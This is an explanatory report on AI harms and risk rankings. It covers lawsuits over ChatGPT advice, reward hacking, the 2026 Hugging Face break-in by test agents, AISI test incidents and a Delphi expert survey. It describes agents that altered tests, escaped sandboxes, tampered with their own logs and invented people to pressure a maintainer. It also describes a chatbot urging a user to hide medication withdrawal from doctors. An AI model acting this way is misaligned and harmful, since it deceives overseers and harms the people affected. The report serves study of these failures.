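*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to testing cause, because it randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who thought of it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the researchers could not assign that belief at random.

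This null result is reassuring about short, regular use by ordinary volunteers. It provides little evidence about someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot for five hours a night, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign a vulnerable person to do that for a year.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Their accounts are allegations, and according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families are still learning whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

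Some of the claims concern wrong advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their claim that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn, but it had not yet answered in court when the article appeared. *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say* (Field, 2026) describes another suit, in which the parents of a student who died of an overdose allege that ChatGPT coached him to combine two drugs without warning him of the danger.

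Wan apparently had doubts. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), a Swedish news report, cites a New York Times count of at least 158 times that she expressed worry to the chatbot. If the account is right, she checked the advice with the system that gave it, as the New York lawyer had done.

Other claims concern the user's relationship with the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate's suit to continue. He decided only that it could run alongside a separate state case brought by the mother's estate, and did not rule on what caused the deaths.

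The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy into nihilism over three months and did not alert anyone when he asked about ending his life. They say he had no history of mental health problems.

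Realtid reports that one judge in San Francisco is now handling the coordinated California cases. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the states allege the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

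The chat logs in these cases are unusually detailed evidence of what a chatbot told someone before a death, but they can't show what that person would have done without it. A court has to judge that from one person's life. The number of lawsuits also can't show whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides. Jones and colleagues cite more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide each week even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have used one recently.

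### Why the harm still counts as emerging

Saeri and colleagues classify overreliance as an emerging harm, although researchers have studied it for a long time. Their panel ranked it 8th of 24 risks by concern but only 20th by severity. One reason for the "emerging" label may be that the harm is often gradual. If a doctor's detection rate falls by six percentage points over several months, the harm can't be traced to a particular day, and each missed growth looks like an error doctors have always made.

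Incidents are also hard to attribute to overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to search 1,339 incidents for people who had relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three models agreed. Whether checking was adequate is easy to judge for a lawyer who never looked up a case, but much harder for a doctor with 30 patients waiting, who would have to neglect some of them to double-check the software's advice on the others. The same event could be classified as human error, a software fault or overreliance.

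Relying on AI advice can both help and harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved without help. To measure the harm from overreliance, investigators would therefore have to subtract the errors that AI prevented from those it caused, whereas for fraud, which doesn't benefit its victims, they can just add up the losses.

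More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to an OpenAI figure reported by IBTimes UK. Without it, some would have seen a doctor, while others would have asked a relative or done nothing. An incident database may record people harmed by following bad advice, but it won't include those who got to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to go.

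## AI systems that pursue unintended goals

AI systems that pursue unintended goals can do damage even when they work very well, whereas the damage from overreliance usually comes from wrong answers that nobody checks. Training can lead to unintended goals because developers may reward the wrong thing, or may reward the right thing in conditions so narrow that the system learns a different goal.

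### Rewarding the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is possible because the score is only a proxy for what the developers want.

Suppose a coding model has to repair a faulty program and is scored on how many of 10 tests the program then passes. An honest repair passes 8. The model can instead alter the tests so that all 10 pass, leaving the program broken. Early in training, it repairs the program honestly in 95 of every 100 attempts and alters the tests in the other 5.

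- Average score: (0.95 × 8) + (0.05 × 10) = 8.1

Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average. An honest repair scores 0.1 below average, so training makes honest repairs slightly rarer. Altering the tests scores 1.9 above average, so training makes that more common. Training keeps pushing in the same direction until the model hardly ever makes an honest repair, although nobody wanted this.

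The developers could check for altered tests and give zero to any attempt they catch. If the check catches a share *p* of the alterations, cheating scores 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. Catching more than one in five brings this below 8, which removes the incentive to cheat.

Impossible tasks are harder to deal with because an honest attempt scores 0, so cheating scores higher on average unless the check catches every case. One remedy is to give some credit for reporting that a task can't be done. If an honest report scores 3 points, a check that catches more than 7 in 10 alterations is enough to make honest reporting score higher on average than cheating.

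### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the training score is correct. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, researchers can't tell from the score which one the system has learned. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game that rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

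The coding model could go wrong in the same way even if it could not alter any tests. Suppose every test in training is correct, so that a program passes them all if and only if it works. The model may learn the goal of making programs work or the goal of making tests pass, and it gets a perfect score either way. If a customer later gives it a working program and a faulty test, it will report the fault if it learned to make programs work, but break the program if it learned to make tests pass.

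Better scoring helps against reward hacking, and more varied training helps against goal misgeneralisation. But a developer may face both problems at once, because a model that has been rewarded for cheating can keep cheating in new situations. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its training tasks. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

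### From a boat race to current models

The best-known early case is from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, collecting points without finishing the race. This did no harm outside the game, and anyone watching could see what had gone wrong.

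Reward hacking is harder to spot in models that write software. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent of runs on a broader set, mostly of software tasks. METR thought that o3 probably cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and what the model could see.

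OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes more elaborate cases, though it reports that most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. One agent assigned to recreate a software package obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. It had first questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed. OpenAI also found that one training run had rewarded attempts to look for hidden files or test the limits of the system, and that these attempts became more common over the run.

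The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The incidents involved agents from more than one company, but the count doesn't show how often such behavior occurs, because it doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble.

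### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. It intended the agents to work offline and, in most cases, separately.

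Agents got past these restrictions, exchanged messages and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. It found no effect on its customers' other models or data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers, but it delayed some of its research and spent heavily on security afterwards.

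OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

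### What the agents were after

Early accounts said the agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and had not acted with malicious intent. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a more complicated conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

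About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not give them the hidden text. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. Within hours, agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to disguise their cheating, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

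OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents by motive. These agents had joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals, and each could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
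|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two motives overlap so much that the early accounts were incomplete rather than wrong. When the AI model picked one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its behaviour.

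In the records that the investigators checked for objections, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part or limited what they did. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. But such concerns rarely stopped the agents. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

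Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found clear evidence of tampering, all of it small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the records. The agents' reasoning about the tampering was about the automated scorer, and the investigators saw only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people.

These findings cover less than a week of activity. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes made mistakes, and they could not run the main model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

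OpenAI's explanation includes both routes to an unintended goal. OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, and notes that the agents hardly ever gave up. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The unauthorised messages are closer to goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI had trained models to cooperate in settings where it allowed this, and believes they carried the habit into settings where it did not.

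Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the July test was scored. Financiarul reports that an agent that admitted failure received the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for the behaviour. As with the impossible task in the coding example, an agent had nothing to lose by cheating. OpenAI now plans to give models credit for stopping safely or pointing out that a task is broken.

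### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the limits of the test.

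AISI attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21 per cent for Mythos 5 may overstate how often agents would start the behaviour independently, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

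In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that several attempts nearly succeeded. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

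AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain their behavior. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not thought this necessary.

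AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, the case is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive people, but the harm to the maintainer would have been the same.

### Later incidents and a lawsuit

OpenAI first treated the July break-in mainly as a security problem, but by September it attributed the incident to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. That month, its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the break-in as the most severe case of its kind among the company's models. An incident database could reasonably have filed it under either security or misalignment.

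On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. SGGP's Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* adds that the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

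The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly left its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in, which is a long time for software that can act in seconds. That was still much faster than in July, when 11 days passed between agents reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in.

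Fortune's report, as relayed by Financiarul, put the number of incidents across the leading laboratories at more than 100 in October. This total can't be compared directly with METR's 44 or California's 80, because the three counts cover different companies and different kinds of behaviour. All three also reflect tests more than ordinary use, since laboratories record what their agents do in tests in great detail.

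### Do such systems have goals?

Two panellists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues disagreed about whether AI systems can have goals, and the July incident gives each of them some support.

One of them defended a looser usage of "goal", which can be tested in practice by checking whether a system tries another way to reach the same result when the first is blocked. A chess program has a goal in this sense because it finds another way to win when its opponent blocks the first. The agents in July behaved similarly. When one approach failed, they tried others, in some cases for days, and someone who knew only that they were working towards a passing mark could have predicted that they would keep trying.

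Other facts better fit the other panellist's view that AI systems have no goals. People designed the scoring, set tasks that could not be solved and trained the models to cooperate. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack computer systems in the same test more than a hundredfold. New instructions would not change a human burglar's goals that much.

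The agents also picked up goals from one another, if they had goals at all. One stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". After reading the same message board, some agents dropped their own tasks to gain access and gather information for the group, while others left.

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, calls such incidents "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison works on either view, because a genie in a folk tale grants the wish as worded, not as meant, whether or not it wants anything for itself.

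The dispute hardly matters for counting damage that has already happened, because Hugging Face had to repair its servers whichever panellist was right. It matters more for predictions, because a system that works towards whatever its latest instructions suggest will probably stop when the task ends, while a system with a stable goal of its own might not.

### From recorded cases to loss of control

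The recorded damage from unintended goal pursuit is limited. It includes the break-in at Hugging Face, some failed attacks on other people and smaller accidents such as the deleted database table. What some experts fear is a lasting loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems and have no way to regain that ability. Nothing like this has happened. An argument that leads from the recorded cases to that outcome needs at least five steps:

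1. AI agents sometimes take harmful actions that their developers do not want.
2. They will also do so in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards in place.
3. More capable agents will be able to do far greater damage before anyone stops them.
4. Some of them will keep working to stay out of human control, beyond the end of any one task.
5. People will fail to regain control.

The first step is now well documented. The second has some support, because the agent that deleted the table was reportedly doing ordinary work for a company. But AISI saw no clear sign of agents outside tests behaving as its own did, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that safeguards help a lot. They may still not be enough if companies use agents very widely. If an agent misbehaved in 1 of every 10 tasks without safeguards and 1 of every 1,000 with them, a million tasks with safeguards would still produce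 1,000 cases.

The third step depends on whether containment measures keep pace with the abilities of AI systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to match the July agents soon. However, AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and OpenAI has tightened its monitoring since July.

The fourth step is the weakest. The July agents were trying to pass a test. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when a large share of their runs ended at once early on 12 July. Those runs included those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified in the attack. The agents showed little sign of trying to hide from people, which an agent planning to stay out of human control would have had good reason to do.

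A theoretical argument supports the fourth step. An agent that is switched off can't finish its task, and access to more computers and information helps with almost any task. A capable agent with a long enough task could therefore have a reason to resist being stopped, even if it placed no value on power or survival. The July agents showed a small part of this pattern. They collected credentials with no clear use in mind, and some whose runs were about to end passed their notes to others, so a project could continue after the agent that began it had stopped.

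Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. A reader commented that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This explanation sounds less alarming, but it fits the theoretical argument, which assumes nothing worse than a system that tries very hard. There is no recorded case, however, of such effort continuing after the task was over.

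On the fifth step, people have stopped the agents in each of these incidents. This shows that people can control current systems once they notice a problem, but it is weak evidence about whether they could control much more capable ones.

A made-up example shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose the first step is certain, and the second, third and fifth each have a 50 per cent chance of being true if the steps before them are. If one person gives the fourth step a 2 per cent chance and another gives it 40 per cent, the first will put the chance that all five steps are true at 0.25 per cent and the second will put it at 5 per cent.

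- First person: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25 per cent
- Second person: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5 per cent

They agree about every recorded incident and three of the four uncertain steps, yet their answers differ twentyfold. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 9 per cent, even with practical safeguards. That estimate can't settle the disagreement, because it also covers disasters after which people would still be in control.

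A single agent that finished its work, hid from its operators and kept itself running would be stronger evidence about the fourth step than another break-in like the one in July, even if the break-in did far more damage. Another break-in would add to the evidence for the first three steps.

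## How 272 experts ranked AI risks

The Delphi panel estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios for the next five years. The 9 per cent figure for misalignment is one of the resulting 48 estimates, each an average of the experts' opinions. Whether misalignment ranks ahead of fraud depends on which experts were asked, what they counted as a catastrophe, and which of the study's several measures is used.

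### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues looked for people who study or manage the harms of AI. They emailed people in their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form for experts to nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 who qualified, 228 met both conditions.

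The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Of those who named a type of employer, 45 per cent worked for universities. Only nine people worked for companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the analysis.

The first round took place in September 2025, and the experts could revise their ratings in October and again in November. The survey filled in their previous answers each time, which saved effort but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. In all, 214 people completed all three rounds.

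The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT repository. For each risk, experts spread 100 points across five levels, numbered 1 to 5: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Their answers can therefore be used to calculate both the chance of catastrophe and the mean severity for each risk.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues listed no particular measures because they feared that a detailed scenario would influence the answers. They accept that the experts may therefore have had quite different policies in mind.

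Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. As a result, 34 experts rated environmental harm, 163 rated lack of transparency, and between 93 and 125 rated each of the five harms compared here. In a separate question, everyone saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them for the next five years.

### Results for the five harms

Saeri and colleagues present most of their results as charts. The table below includes only results stated in their text, so some entries are limits rather than exact values.

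| Harm | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Rank by severity | Rank by concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3.44 or less | 5 to 18% | 5 to 10% | 6th or lower | 6th or lower |
| Loss of privacy | 3.44 or less | 5 to 18% | 5 to 10% | 6th or lower | 6th or lower |
| Fraud | 3.44 or less | 5 to 18% | 5 to 10% | 6th or lower | 6th or lower |
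| Overreliance | 3.44 or less | 5 to 18% | 5 to 10% | 20th | 8th |
| Unintended goal pursuit | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% | 6th or lower | 6th or lower |

The limits follow from the results for other risks. None of the five harms is among the five most severe risks, and the fifth of those has a mean of 3.44, so the harms' means are no higher than that. Five of the 24 risks still have a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent with mitigations, and none of the five harms is among them. Outside the four risks with the largest falls, mitigations lowered that chance by at most 8 percentage points, so a harm outside those four that ends at 10 per cent or less began at 18 per cent or less.

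These limits are too wide to rank discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud against one another. They do show that no familiar harm topped the panel's list for severity or concern, and neither did unintended goal pursuit (misalignment).

Saeri and colleagues do not compare familiar and emerging risks as groups, so any such comparison goes beyond their findings. The risks that their executive summary calls emerging are spread over most of the list. Dangerous capabilities and weapons share the highest mean severity, while only four risks rank below overreliance. Much of the emerging risks' apparent lead comes from weapons and dangerous capabilities, which are outside this comparison. Excluding them leaves only misalignment, with a fairly high chance of catastrophe, and low-ranked overreliance.

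### Why the order depends on the measure

The figures for the five most severe risks show how much the ranking depends on the measure used. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result. "Power centralisation" means whoever controls powerful AI gains too much wealth and power.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
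|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |
| Misalignment, for comparison | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |

False information ranks fifth by mean severity. It ranks no higher than sixth by chance of catastrophe, because the other four risks and misalignment were all given a higher chance. The experts evidently thought false information more likely to do serious damage short of a catastrophe, which raises its mean severity.

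For example, one panellist gave discrimination a 70 per cent chance of causing substantial harm, a 30 per cent chance of causing severe harm and no chance of causing a catastrophe. The mean of that answer is 3.3, not far below the panel's means for its most severe risks.

Two invented risks make the difference plainer:

| Share of points at each level | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
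|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable risk | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Unpredictable risk | 30% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 2.85 |

The predictable risk has the higher mean, although it has no chance of a catastrophe and the unpredictable one has a 20 per cent chance. The mean counts every step up the scale equally, but the damage at each level does not rise in equal steps. A minor financial loss starts at $10,000, a substantial one at $1 million, a severe one at $100 million and a catastrophic one at $100 billion. If each outcome costs the lowest amount for its level, the expected losses are:

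- Predictable risk: (0.1 × $10,000) + (0.7 × $1 million) + (0.2 × $100 million) = about $21 million
- Unpredictable risk: (0.15 × $10,000) + (0.15 × $1 million) + (0.2 × $100 million) + (0.2 × $100 billion) = about $20 billion

The unpredictable risk's expected harm is nearly 1,000 times as high. Almost all of that harm comes from the top severity level, so the chance of catastrophe matters more than mean severity when ranking risks by expected harm. Mean severity is more useful for deciding what kind of damage to prepare for in most cases.

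The ranking also changes with the scenario. Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but not among the five that stay above 10 per cent with mitigations. Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) replace them.

The experts estimated that mitigations would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from misalignment. This might mean that they consider misalignment easier to reduce than other risks, or that they expect work on it to go ahead in any case. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. Their study can't distinguish between these three explanations. A panellist who rated overreliance wondered how much the neat reductions reflected a habit of choosing round numbers such as 5 or 10.

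Some differences between the ranked risks are too small to mean much. The top five means lie within 0.05 of each other on a five-point scale. The 95 per cent interval for the chance of catastrophe from false information is 8.9 to 18.1 per cent, which overlaps with the interval for weapons, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. These intervals show how far the averages might shift with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth.

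The order changed again when the risks were ranked by the experts' top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the panel, followed by power centralisation, large-scale disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities, at 21.6 per cent. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent. The leading concern received only about twice that share, so the panel was far from agreed.

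Overreliance ranks much higher by concern than by severity, perhaps because experts chose their top concerns for reasons the severity scale leaves out. One panellist chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is hard to reverse, and deliberately passed over privacy breaches because they thought institutions would probably bring them under control. Another chose privacy because exposed data help criminals commit fraud and manipulate people. A third preferred risks that were already happening and did not depend on "speculative breakthroughs".

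Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may also find risks outside their field more striking. Only people who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity, but the whole panel chose the top concerns. The gap between its severity rank and its rank as a top concern could therefore mean that specialists worry less about overreliance than the rest of the panel does, or that everyone worries about it for reasons other than its severity over five years.

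### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale has to compare deaths with lost money, and it does so by putting them on the same level. Dividing the lowest loss at each level by the lowest number of deaths gives an implied price for a life:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | From 1 | From $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | From 100 | From $100 million | $1 million |
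| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | From $100 billion | $100,000 |

The dollar value per life falls tenfold at the top level. It is also low compared with the figures above $10 million that US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, 1 million deaths would equal $10 trillion in losses, which is 100 times the threshold for a financial catastrophe. So a harm that mainly costs money can reach the top level far more easily than one that mainly kills people.

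Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts, who found the original $10 billion threshold for a financial catastrophe too low. Some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion; they were not trying to put a price on lives. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One panellist asked where to put such losses.

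If the researchers had kept the original, lower threshold, some experts might have counted present-day fraud and cybercrime as catastrophes. That threshold would probably have made less difference to misalignment, because misalignment had no record of losses in the billions. The comparison between fraud and misalignment therefore depends partly on the researchers' decision to raise the threshold after a pilot test.

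The scale gives no dollar value for discrimination or loss of privacy. It rates "apartheid-like conditions" as only severe, the same level as a loss of $100 million, and discrimination is catastrophic only if the oppression is global. A privacy breach that affects more than 1 million people is severe, and only something like a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy is catastrophic. A panellist who rated privacy thought catastrophes were possible but rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit them over a long period.

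Fraud can reach the top level if enough people lose money, even if society doesn't change. Experts could also count other kinds of damage from the same risk. One expert estimated that biased AI decisions in areas like recruitment, insurance and loans would cost more than $2 billion a year. Another described how fraud could kill people if criminals deceived someone with access to a hospital or water system. But financial losses are much easier to add up for fraud than for discrimination, because rejected job applicants can't know what they would have earned.

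Several comments mention a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion, which does not appear on the published scale. One panellist wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", and comments on discrimination, false information and cyberattacks use the same figure. It probably comes from spreading $100 billion over five years. The comment on false information supports this, since it mentions both a $20 billion level and a total of $100 billion over five years. The comments are anonymous, so one person could have written them all.

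If that explanation is right, some experts added up five years of ordinary losses, while others may have pictured a single disaster. The instructions on the published scale don't specify which to do. The choice matters greatly for fraud. A single $100 billion fraud would be unlike anything on record, but AI fraud of the kinds police already deal with could plausibly exceed $100 billion worldwide over five years. At the rate reported to the FBI for 2024, losses from all internet crime would reach $83 billion in that time.

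An average can hide such a misunderstanding. Suppose nine experts have a single disaster in mind and give it a 5 per cent chance, while a tenth adds up the yearly losses and is certain they will pass the threshold. The average is then 14.5 per cent, though no expert gave an estimate close to that.

It is also unclear whether estimates of harm should subtract benefits. One panellist observed that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even in a flourishing society. Another asked whether the profits that some companies make from a biased system should offset the losses of others. Experts who subtract such gains will give lower estimates than those who don't, even if they expect the same events.

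The experts also had to decide how much damage to attribute to AI. Commenting on Slattery's (2026) forum post about the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk. If not, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks and might be associated with them only because people now use it for nearly everything. This is a good question about fraud and discrimination, which would continue without AI, but it applies less to AI misalignment, which couldn't occur without AI.

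The press release for the study, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against adding the probabilities together. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

- 1 − 0.9 to the 18th power = about 85 per cent

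But if a single event would count under all 18 headings, the chance would be only 10 per cent. An AI system that escaped control and attacked a power grid, for instance, could count as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. Nobody asked the panel how much the risks overlap, so we can't tell from its answers where between 10 and 85 per cent the true figure lies.

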